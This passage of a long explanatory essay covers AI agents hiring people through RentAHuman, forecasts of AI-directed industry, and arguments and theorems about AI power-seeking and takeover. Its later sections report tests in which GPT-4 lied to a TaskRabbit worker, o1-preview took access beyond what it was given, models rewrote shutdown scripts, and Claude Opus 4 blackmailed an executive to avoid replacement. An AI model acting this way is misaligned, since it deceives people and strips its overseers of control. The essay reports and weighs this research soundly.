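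### Agents and the people behind them

Each account on RentAHuman has an identifier that shows how it connects to the site. Mehta and Deshkumar used these identifiers to attribute 204 of the 303 adverts to people using the web pages. The other 99, about a third, came from software, 47 through MCP and 52 through the API. They treat 99 as a minimum because a program can also operate a web browser and look like a person.

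The figure is a minimum for adverts that software posted, not for jobs that an agent decided it needed, because anyone can write a short script that posts 20 adverts in ten minutes. The busiest MCP account posted 20 with a median gap of 28 seconds, which is too fast for careful typing but doesn't show who wanted the work. A few adverts look more like an agent's own idea. One, from an account named Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body", though a person could have asked the agent to write that too.

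The share of adverts posted by software fell to 24% after the first few days. Of the 779 adverts in YeckehZaare's May sample, 676 have a human label and 72 (9%) have an agent or bot label. This doesn't show a further fall, because the labels come from users or the site, and in February 300 of the 303 adverts were labelled "human", including every one that came through MCP or the API. The 72 adverts also came from only 20 displayed names, so a couple of frequent posters could change the percentage.

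The best-documented job shows that an agent and its operators can share control. In March an agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a content creator in Mexico, to return a lobster to the sea for $270. The agent's anonymous operators told Wilkins (*Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*) that it had thought of the job, emailed candidates and chosen Alvarez largely by itself. But it could not see photographs or video, so they told it that the footage did not show the lobster's release, and it then reprimanded Alvarez in public. Alvarez complained that he had worked for two days without pay. The operators said they had sent the money and blamed the site for any delay.

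Klawfman did some of a manager's work here, but its operators gave it money, a way to see and standards for lobster care. Nobody has published a count of jobs in which an agent chose the goal, hired the worker and checked the result without such help. The number may be close to zero or a few dozen, and the public data aren't enough to tell.

### The company since its launch

RentAHuman later joined the spring 2026 group at Y Combinator, an American investor that funds and advises start-ups. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page lists a team of three in San Francisco. Liteplo says on the page that the company reached 500,000 users and $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Recurring revenue usually means subscriptions, so the figure doesn't show that any errands were completed.

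Sign-ups have since slowed. The site claimed to have more than 776,000 people when the JURIST commentary appeared in July, and now claims 787,000 on its home page. The page gives no number for finished jobs. Its headings are now aimed more at ordinary customers, offering sign-holding campaigns, user testing and design comparisons, though it still invites visitors to give their AI a body.

The company also reports running an "AI-managed laundromat" as an experiment in how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. A laundromat would be a much better test than the lobster, because it has regular customers, machines that break and a weekly profit or loss. But the company's description gives no address, staff numbers or results, so its claim is unverified for now.

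Other marketplaces are smaller or do something different. In May, YeckehZaare found one job on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. A check in August found no open jobs on Human Pages and four on GoHireHumans. Y Combinator's *Humwork* describes a company that sells judgement rather than physical labour, connecting agents to human experts within 30 seconds when the agents get stuck.

### Earlier ways of working for software

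Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 and named it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. Companies use it to divide work that computers do badly, such as labelling pictures, into tasks that take a person seconds or minutes. Mechanical Turk had an API from the beginning, so a program could post a job, collect the answer and pay for it two decades before RentAHuman. The Atlantic (2018) interviewed Erica, a worker in Ohio who spent 30 hours a week on surveys and tasks like pressing a key whenever a blue triangle appeared. She made $4 to $5 an hour and withheld her surname because she had read that she could lose her account for criticising Amazon.

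In *Manna*, a story that Marshall Brain published online in 2003, software directs people's physical movements as well. A fast-food restaurant in North Carolina installs a program called Manna, which speaks to the staff through headsets. It tells an employee to walk to the restroom, pick up a particular cloth and wipe a particular surface, and the employee says "OK" after each step. The restaurant runs better. Other companies adopt the program, and their copies exchange records, so a worker fired by one employer can't find a job with another. Later, robots can see well enough to do the work, and the owners no longer need the staff.

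The headset in Brain's story lets unskilled people do work that used to take experience, which raises output but weakens their bargaining power. The threat of a shared record keeps them obedient. A company could use the headset without the shared record.

Before GPT-4's release in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could gather resources and avoid being shut down. When the model needed to pass a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, it asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher was carrying out the model's actions in the browser, so GPT-4, like Klawfman, was not acting unaided. The test did show that a language model could write the messages needed to get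 a worker's help, including a lie.

Cory Doctorow, a Canadian writer on technology, calls a person directed by a machine in this way a "reverse centaur". Chess players used "centaur" for a human who plays with a computer's help, with the human as the head and the machine as the body. In a reverse centaur, the machine is the head. Doctorow's example is a delivery driver whose van has cameras that watch his eyes and mouth and mark him down for looking the wrong way. He serves as an attachment to the van, which can't carry a parcel to the door. This is close to Butler's tenders of machines, but Doctorow, like Marx, blames the machines' owner, in this case the company that bought the cameras.

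### AI directing a whole workforce

Some forecasters expect AI-directed labour to matter on a much larger scale. In *The industrial explosion*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages in which AI could make physical production grow very fast. AI first directs human workers, then robots in automated factories build more robots and factories, and finally very small machines assemble products. The amount of physical labour could eventually double in days. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI has already become far better at mental work than it is today.

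The researcher Carl Shulman gave a similar account in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He pointed out that the world already has billions of capable human bodies. An AI that knew every trade could guide workers through a phone or headset while car plants and other factories switched to building robots.

Output would rise for three reasons. A worker with a camera could repair a boiler she had never seen if an expert talked her through it. A program that tracked every part and person on a site could cut the time people spend waiting. If AI took over most desk jobs, the people who did them would be available for physical work.

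A rough calculation gives some idea of the size of the gain. Suppose that half the world's workers do mainly physical jobs, and that all the others join them. Physical labour doubles, but the number of machines stays the same, so output less than doubles. Economists often assume that output rises with labour to the power of about 0.6 in such a case:

2^0.6 ≈ 1.5

Better direction comes on top. When the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues gave Indian textile factories free management consulting, productivity rose by 17% in the first year, as they reported in 2013. For a higher figure, suppose that workers now lose 30% of their time to waiting, searching and redoing mistakes. Removing all of that loss would raise output by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. Together these give:

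1.5 × 1.17 ≈ 1.8 and 1.5 × 1.43 ≈ 2.1

So physical output might roughly double, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but still far from an explosion. Much larger gains would need new machines or better production methods, which AI might also design. The estimate could be too high, because it assumes that every desk worker moves to a building site, or too low, because an AI could be a much better adviser than a firm of consultants.

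### How long people would stay useful

This stage ends when robots can do the physical work more cheaply than people. Suppose the world has 3.5 billion workers, half of them in physical jobs, and that one robot working 20 hours a day replaces three and a half people on 40-hour weeks. Replacing all the physical workers would take 500 million robots.

If factories made 100,000 such robots in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 500 million during the thirteenth year. Converting car factories could be much quicker. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year, weighing perhaps 1.5 tonnes each. Factories producing a tenth of that mass as 70-kilogram robots would make about 190 million a year and reach 500 million in less than three years, plus the time to convert. This estimate is rough because it considers only mass, and a robot hand with twenty small motors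 is harder to make than a car door.

The calculation assumes robots that work, but current ones often need a person. Broderick (2026) reports in *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots to clean your home* that Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for a robot that vacuums, wipes counters and takes out the trash. De La Cruz (2026) writes in *Present-Day Developments* that a human operator controlled the robot remotely when a San Francisco woman tried it. If that is typical, the customer is renting a person's labour through a machine.

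People are also helping to shorten this period. RentAHuman lists recording household chores for robot training among its uses, so some of its workers are paid to demonstrate jobs that robots may later take. Whether an AI would keep trading with people after robots became cheaper is a separate question.

The timing also matters for safety. A newsletter version of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* notes that many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. As long as people build and run all physical infrastructure, an AI that wanted to act against them would need many of them to cooperate.

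### Management, law and refusal

Better instructions don't help a worker who is waiting for cement. On a well-run site, workers already spend most of their time lifting, cutting and driving, which spoken instructions barely speed up. The AI would also need to know what is happening, either through cameras and sensors in places that now have none or by asking for proof, as RentAHuman's requesters do. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of adverts required photographs, 31% required something that identified the worker and 19% required repeated checks. Providing this proof takes time away from the work. These limits seem to me to rule out a tenfold gain from direction alone, though not a doubling.

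Law is a weaker obstacle than it first looks. The JURIST commentary points out that an agent has no legal identity, so an unpaid worker can't sue it and must find the developer, the account's owner or the platform. Courts also disagree about gig workers. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, while a court in Amsterdam recently reached the opposite conclusion in a similar case. The lawyer expects that the more exactly a program specifies a task, the stronger the argument that the worker is an employee. A 2024 European Union directive requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a platform worker. But a company that uses AI to direct its own staff already has a legal identity and employment contracts. It would have to follow rules on pay, safety and surveillance, which would slow it down but not stop it.

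Refusal could be more serious. Rogers stopped answering an agent because he felt tricked into promoting a start-up, and a whole workforce that felt badly treated could strike. If physical work became the main limit on a booming economy, workers could ask for high wages or a say in how the software operates. But millions of former office workers looking for jobs at the same time would push wages down. More than half a million people joined RentAHuman within three weeks, when it offered only about 12,000 places, which suggests how quickly a surplus of workers can form.

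### Consent, pay and the ability to leave

A warehouse worker who takes instructions from software through a headset may be an ordinary employee. She agreed to the job, is paid and can resign, and her employer is still responsible for what the software tells her to do. The term "subordinated" applies once she can no longer refuse the instructions or leave without ruinous loss, regardless of who started the software.

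Consent means less when workers don't know what they are agreeing to. The JURIST commentary describes how an agent could divide a stalker's request into small errands for different people, each of whom would see only something harmless. Like Dneprov's players, who translated a sentence without knowing it, they wouldn't know what they were doing together, but their work would have a real victim. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, lists worker consent and the screening of prohibited tasks among the problems that such markets still have to solve. Telling workers who is paying and why would help, but in February RentAHuman's labels didn't even show who was paying.

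On RentAHuman, the requester reviews the proof and decides whether a job is finished, so a worker may do all the work and not be paid, as Alvarez says happened to him. That is bad treatment, but people can and do leave. Mistreatment more easily becomes subordination when a worker has no other income, or when one company holds the work history and ratings that other employers would want to see.

Rogers had a salary, and when he didn't reply, the agent could only write again. Erica could close her browser too, but she was careful about what she told a journalist because she wanted to keep her account. In *Manna*, a worker who takes off the headset is shut out of every other job that uses the program.

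## The argument that people are made of usable atoms

A worker on RentAHuman has some bargaining power as long as an agent has no body of its own. In the best-known argument about AI and human extinction, people lack even that, because a machine destroys them for raw material and has no other use for them. Readers often confuse this argument with the story of *The Matrix*. But Yudkowsky, who gave the argument its most famous wording, had called the film's human batteries "silly" seven years before he wrote it.

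### The line about atoms

Yudkowsky (2007) wrote that an AI would neither hate people nor love them, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The sentence appears in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008).

The sentence comes after a story about molecular nanotechnology, which is manufacturing with machines small enough to place individual atoms. In the story, an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person works out how to design proteins, has laboratories make and deliver them, and assembles them into the first tiny machines. This takes about a week, enough time for the AI to do more than 19,000 years' worth of thinking. Yudkowsky admits that he made up this route and suspects that more thought would turn up a better one. The machines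 could then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit the AI's aim. People would survive only if the AI took account of them when it chose the new arrangement.

The argument can do without nanotechnology and the one-week timetable. It has four steps:

1. A capable AI has some aim that it pursues by acting in the world.
2. Energy, matter and safety from interference help with most aims.
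3. People hold these things, need them to live, or might interfere.
4. Nothing in the AI's aim protects people.

If all four are true, the AI has a reason to take what people need or to stop them from interfering, and no reason to hold back. It need not be hostile to people, just as someone who drains a marsh to build a house need not dislike frogs. But a weak AI that fought people would probably lose, so the argument also assumes a machine powerful enough to win.

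### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal, such as getting energy or staying in operation, is something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any other aim. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), one of the earliest papers on the subject, uses the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also chooses better moves with more computing power, so it has a reason to get more.

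Omohundro, a computer scientist, expected advanced AI systems of any design to improve themselves, clarify their goals, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He thought a system with harmless goals could still cause harm, but that careful design could prevent it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they file one because not doing so would interfere with their other aims. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains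 of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, so he can leave open whether a fully rational being would also be moral.

Bostrom's second thesis is instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. IEET, a technology think tank, explained in 2014 that instrumental convergence would make an AI's behaviour slightly more predictable even to someone who did not know its final goal.

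An AI with a modest goal could still keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI has no other goal to pursue. The example works only if using the extra resources has no downside for the AI's goal.

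Bostrom added several qualifications that popular versions of the argument tend to omit. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it, or for one that faces equally powerful rivals. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi might help people for years because this gets it more digits. It would stop helping when it expected to get more digits by destroying people. In a footnote, Bostrom wrote that people may be threats to such an AI and are certainly physical resources.

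Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined the two theses with the claim that the first superintelligent machine might gain a decisive lead over everyone else. It still mentioned the atoms in human bodies, but added the much more important point that people also depend on many other resources nearby.

### Horses and chickens

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares summarized its argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die "as a side effect".

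The book considers whether an AI would keep people because they were useful. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first. Davidson, Hadshar and Shulman describe this period of AI-directed labour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose their value after it.

A course blog at Bucknell University summarises the book's two comparisons. People looked after horses while they needed them for transport, and stopped when engines did the job better. People still breed chickens because nobody has invented a replacement, but most chickens do not live well.

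*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the book's website, argues that horses survived the car because people like them. Even so, the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, and an 80% fall in the human population would mean 6.4 billion deaths. The page adds that even fewer real horses would be left if people could buy an artificial one that was cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride.

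The comparison with horses is weak in one respect, because people, unlike horses, can vote and start out owning the land, the companies and the computers. They could decide what the machines do and live on what the machines produce. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that ownership only protects people from an AI that has to respect it. Both sides may be right, since ownership could protect people from weaker AIs but not from stronger ones.

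### What eight billion bodies would yield

Taken literally, the line about atoms is a claim about the value of human bodies as material, which is easy to test. Cole's estimate was 602 megajoules for a man of 66 kilograms. Many people are lighter than that, so 530 megajoules is a reasonable average:

530 × 10⁶ J × 8 × 10⁹ people ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁸ J

The world uses that much energy in about two and a half days. Sunlight delivers the same amount to Earth in 24 seconds, based on the figure of 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts that Freitas (1999) gives in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*.

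The atoms in human bodies are no more valuable than the energy. People are 61% oxygen, 23% carbon and 10% hydrogen by weight, all of which are common. At 58 kilograms each, the weight used for the 530-megajoule figure, eight billion people contain about 10¹¹ kilograms of carbon. All living things together contain roughly 10,000 times as much, and the world's coal about 100,000 times as much. Coal is also easier to collect, because people can move and resist.

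The land that feeds people is a different matter. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland. Allowing for night and clouds, each square metre receives perhaps 180 watts of sunlight, and a solar panel could turn a fifth of that into electricity:

16 × 10¹² m² × 180 W/m² × 0.2 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁴ W

This is about 30 times the world's present energy use. Panels on that land would produce as much energy in two hours as every human body contains, and would keep working for decades. A machine would therefore get far more energy from people's fields than from their bodies.

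A machine might also have reason to remove people as opponents, because they can cut off its electricity, destroy its data centres or build a second AI with a conflicting aim. This motive would apply even if human bodies were worthless to the machine, as long as people could still stop it. Cutting people off from computers might be enough, so the motive leads to extinction only if killing them is easier or more certain to work than disarming them.

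### Machines that eat the biosphere

People could also die as a side effect of what the machine does with everything else. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worked through an extreme case, calculating how fast tiny self-copying machines could turn all living matter into more of themselves. Eric Drexler had warned of this danger, usually called "grey goo", in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Freitas preferred the term "ecophagy", or eating the environment. His machines need no intelligence, but the same physics would limit an AI that used them.

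They would eat living things rather than rock because living things supply both carbon and energy. Ordinary rock has little of either. Freitas put the mass of all life at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 1.2 × 10¹⁵ is carbon that could become machines. (A 2018 census by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues found about half as much carbon.) The smallest workable machine might have 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and need about 100 seconds to build its own mass. With continuous growth at that rate, the time to convert everything is:

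100 s × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 s

The natural logarithm, ln, appears because the growth is exponential. A single speck too small to see would consume the living world in just over two hours if nothing slowed it down.

Distance would slow it a little. Machines that drifted on the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to spread around the world from one place. If somebody released them at a million evenly spaced sites, they would need only 40 minutes.

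Heat is a much harder limit. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram would release about 100 megajoules, which comes to 5 × 10²³ joules for all life. The planet can only get rid of this heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. Spread over 20 months, the extra heat is about 10¹⁶ watts, or 5.5% on top of the sunlight. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so from a starting point of 281 kelvins in Freitas's simple model:

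281 × (1.055^¼ − 1) ≈ 4°C

Faster machines would make the planet hotter. If they finished the last doubling in 12 days, the surface would reach the boiling point of water, and living things would boil before the machines could process them. Freitas concluded that any such attack would be slow enough or hot enough for people to detect, and that people could then respond with defensive machines of similar quality.

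That conclusion may be too optimistic. In one of his examples, the machines grow at full speed until they weigh 50 million tonnes, when waste heat begins to limit them. Their heat is proportional to their mass, so until about 13 minutes before that point they would release less heat than human industry does today. Their remaining growth would take seven months, but the defenders would already face a vast number of machines. An AI in charge of them could also prepare for detection, which mindless replicators cannot do.

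Hal Finney, a programmer and regular writer on the Extropians' mailing list, had a number of concerns about Freitas's paper, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000) he also thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often relied on generalities. Anyone who disagrees with Freitas can change the copying time or the heat per kilogram and see how the result changes. Nobody has built a machine like the ones Freitas describes, and he thought they would be very hard to design and highly unlikely to arise by accident.

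His heat calculation also applies to ordinary factories that run on nuclear power. An extra 10¹⁶ watts is about 500 times the world's present energy use, or nine doublings. That would take more than three centuries at 2% growth a year, but nine years if an industrial explosion doubled energy use every year. The AI in charge could make the planet very hard to live on without trying to take anyone's atoms or land.

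### Trade

Economists have a well-known reason to expect the strong to trade with the weak. Yudkowsky (2024) explains it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, using two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| Country | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries end up with the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Trade helps both countries through comparative advantage, because Freedonia's lead is larger in buns than in hot dogs.

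The economist Noah Smith applied the idea of comparative advantage to AI. According to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, an essay that disputes his conclusion, he argues that a worker can keep a job that someone else would do better, because the other person has something more valuable to do. Smith thinks a limit on the number of chips would have the same effect, with AIs doing the most valuable work and people being paid to do the rest.

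Yudkowsky replies that the hot dog calculation assumes both countries continue to exist and keep their land. If Freedonia could seize Sylvania's fields and get more from them than it gets from trade, the table gives no reason for it not to. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

Cropland is about 2,000 square metres per person. Solar panels on that area would supply 72 kilowatts on average, enough for 29 of the Rubin processors from the comparison with human brains. An AI that could take the land freely would gain more by trading with the person only if their work was worth more to it than the work of 29 processors, minus the cost of the panels and chips.

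While chips are scarce, that cost is high and the land is worth little to the AI, as Smith's argument requires. An AI would also have easier places to start than farmland. Solar panels across the Sahara could supply more than 20 times the world's present energy use. Conflict over farmland would therefore come only after a huge expansion. Smith accepts that people could be in trouble if they had to bid against AIs for land and energy.

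*AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more hopefully that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialise and trade, and that people will own the AIs and spend the proceeds on things other people make. A commenter points out that comparative advantage guarantees people work, but not that the work will pay enough to eat, and the reply is "I agree". The post's case therefore depends mostly on people owning the AIs.

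### A little sunlight

Another objection is that the solar system is so large that an AI could leave Earth alone and lose very little. Earth intercepts only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the sunlight.

Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77, which was the same fraction of his fortune of about $170 billion at the time. Arnault can easily afford it, but this does not mean that he will send it to a stranger. Yudkowsky's point is that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the machine wants people to live, rather than on how rich it is. He notes that 800 gigawatts would be enough to run all eight billion human bodies. Growing their food under lamps, at the generous 5% efficiency assumed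 for the Matrix, would take about 16 terawatts, which is still less than a ten-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth.

If saving everyone would take so few resources, there is some reason for hope, because an AI that cared about people only very slightly might still do it. Yudkowsky answers that there are so many possible things to care about that a billionaire who spent $77 at a time on random ones would run out of money before reaching any particular one. This is a good answer if an AI's concerns are random. But developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for helping people, so some concern for people seems a much less arbitrary result than a taste for counting sand. That concern could still be distorted, like the goal that results in pods full of living people in the LessWrong version of *The Matrix*.

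### Theorems about power

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove part of the argument mathematically, in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". Their model world is a set of states, and an agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward in the long run. They measure the power of a state by how much reward an agent starting there could collect, averaged over many possible reward functions.

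A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose that an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one state, or stay on and choose among three others. It remains forever in whichever state it reaches. If the four states' rewards are assigned at random in the same way, "off" has the highest reward one time in four, so staying on is optimal for three-quarters of reward functions. With 999 alternatives to "off", the share rises to 99.9%. This result doesn't require giving the agent a desire to survive. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for worlds with this kind of symmetry, in which one choice leaves open a copy of every option the other does, plus additional ones.

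The theorem covers agents that act optimally in a world they understand completely, and it counts reward functions regardless of which ones training would produce. Turner later criticised the paper's focus on optimal policies as a poor guide to trained networks. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli published a result that does not require optimal behaviour. It covers any decision-making method that people could redirect towards many different targets, but it still counts possible targets and does not predict which one training would produce.

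In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were random. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more options open. He did not find a general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that these results only weakly support the argument that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe.

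The size of the tendency matters because an agent can be biased towards keeping its options open and still usually do something else. In a simple example, 90 doors lead to one outcome each and another ten lead to two each. If each of the 110 outcomes is equally likely to be the best, each of the ten doors is twice as likely to lead to it as any of the other 90, but the best outcome is behind one of those ten only 20 times in 110, or 18% of the time. Turner's off-switch case gives a much higher figure because it has only two choices, one of which rules out everything else.

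Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions what it means for resources to promote an AI's goal, as Bostrom's argument requires. Promoting a goal might mean making it more likely, but that depends on what the comparison is. A second planet full of computers hardly changes the odds for a chess program that already wins every game. Sharadin considers this account and one based on how well an action fits a goal, and finds that neither supports Bostrom's conclusion. For a goal with no upper limit, such as calculating more digits of pi, the connection with resources looks much more secure.

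Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considers four objections to the framework. One is that moral truths might change a superintelligent machine's goals, and another is that human motives do not divide neatly into final and instrumental goals. He thinks the objections call for caution about the framework's predictions but are far from conclusive.

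### Do trained systems have such aims?

Much of this debate assumes an agent with a definite goal, and it is unclear how well that describes a language model. Developers train it to predict text and then to produce answers that score well, without writing a goal into it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, describes Omohundro's view as the misguided idea that an AI's goal always justifies the means.

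The host of Clearer Thinking raised a simpler doubt, asking Soares why it shouldn't be reassuring that ChatGPT and Claude seem to be trying to help and mostly do. Soares answered with a comparison to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced appetites that happened to serve that end, and people with contraceptives now satisfy some of those appetites without having children. Training might likewise produce a system whose motives lead to helpful behaviour during training and to something else when its options change. The comparison shows how this could happen but not how often it would, and engineers can test and correct a model in ways that natural selection could not.

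Yudkowsky also gives a commercial reason to expect determined AIs. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Customers pay for systems that keep working on hard problems, so training rewards persistence. That seems right, but people can be very persistent at work without wanting more than the job requires.

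His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. The model had to break into a program on another machine and retrieve a secret string of text, but a fault had stopped the program from starting. While looking for the problem, the model found that somebody had left the host computer's control interface open, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret. OpenAI noted that the model had gathered more access than it was given when its goal proved impossible, a small case of an instrumental goal. The access served the assigned task, though, and OpenAI reported no attempt to keep it.

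In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut them down. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, rewrote the shutdown program so they could carry on. In one condition a model interfered in 97% of runs, and some models interfered even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment but told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The resistance disappeared in the models they tested. They concluded that the models had probably been confused about which instruction mattered more. Palisade later found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance in most models but did not eliminate it in all.

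Anthropic ran a more elaborate test that year on 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email for a fictional firm. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, though the experimenters had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid being replaced. In a version where the model wrote down whether the situation was real or a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs it labelled real and 6.5% of those it labelled a test.

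That difference makes the results hard to interpret. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test may behave worse in real use than it did in testing. But the models may also have been playing a part, since a story about a threatened AI with a secret to exploit suggests that the AI will exploit it. These tests all used models from 2024 and 2025, and agents can now work unattended for much longer, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

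The tests are also better evidence about interference than about resource gathering. They show that some models will get around an obstacle, including a person's decision to switch them off, to finish a task or remain in use. Taking over farmland would require a system that kept gathering resources well beyond what any task needed. An experimenter could test for this on a small scale by letting a model finish its work and then leaving spare money or computing power within its reach, as in Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips.

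## How to tell a speculative picture from a risk analysis

People rely on fictional evidence when they treat a story's events as if somebody had observed them, and base a forecast on them. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first asked if he meant something like *The Matrix*, the *Terminator* films or Asimov's robots. He replied that he tried not to generalise from fictional evidence. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* popularised the term, which he first used in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461.

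Few people knowingly treat fiction as evidence, since they know that characters like Neo are invented. But according to a summary by MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, writers invent and select events for the purposes of fiction, so the events don't represent the real world. Someone who has seen ten films about AI may remember ten rebellions, but all ten came from writers who needed a conflict, and watching more films would not make the sample more representative.

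Readers who make allowances for exaggeration can still be misled, because people adjust too little from whatever number or picture they start with. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Someone who starts from *The Terminator* and takes away the time travel may likewise end up with a picture of the risk that is too close to the film.

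In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described a "good-story bias". If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. Hardly any film shows humanity suddenly dying out without warning, because the audience would have nobody to follow. Yet that could be more likely than a few heroes defeating an army of robots.

### Why more detail can mislead

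In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely the same break was to happen along with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break. Both events together can't be more likely than the break alone, because every future that contains both also contains the break. The forecasters made this mistake, called the conjunction error, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

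*The Matrix* has many such details. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that everything above it in the table has already happened.

| Added detail | Chance of this step | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems escape human control | 20% | 20% |
| They fight a war with people | 50% | 10% |
| People block out the sun | 10% | 1% |
| The machines keep the survivors alive | 10% | 0.1% |
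| They use the survivors for energy | 5% | 0.005% |

The full story has a one in 20,000 chance of happening, though each detail makes it easier to picture. Readers can substitute their own numbers, but the probability in the last column can never rise as steps are added. Even if every step had an 80% chance, the whole story would have only a 33% chance.

Serious arguments face the same arithmetic. The argument about atoms had four steps, and if someone gives each of them 80%, the conclusion gets 41%. But multiplying the steps of one story can also make a general danger look too small. If there were ten independent ways to lose control of AI, each with a chance of 2%, the chance of at least one happening would be:

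1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

So the tiny probability of human batteries is a poor reason to dismiss every other way in which AI might escape control.

### What fiction is good for

H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next year. The novel was a poor guide to the real weapon, since Wells's bombs went on exploding for days, but it presented the possibility of atomic bombs to a physicist who could work out whether they were feasible.

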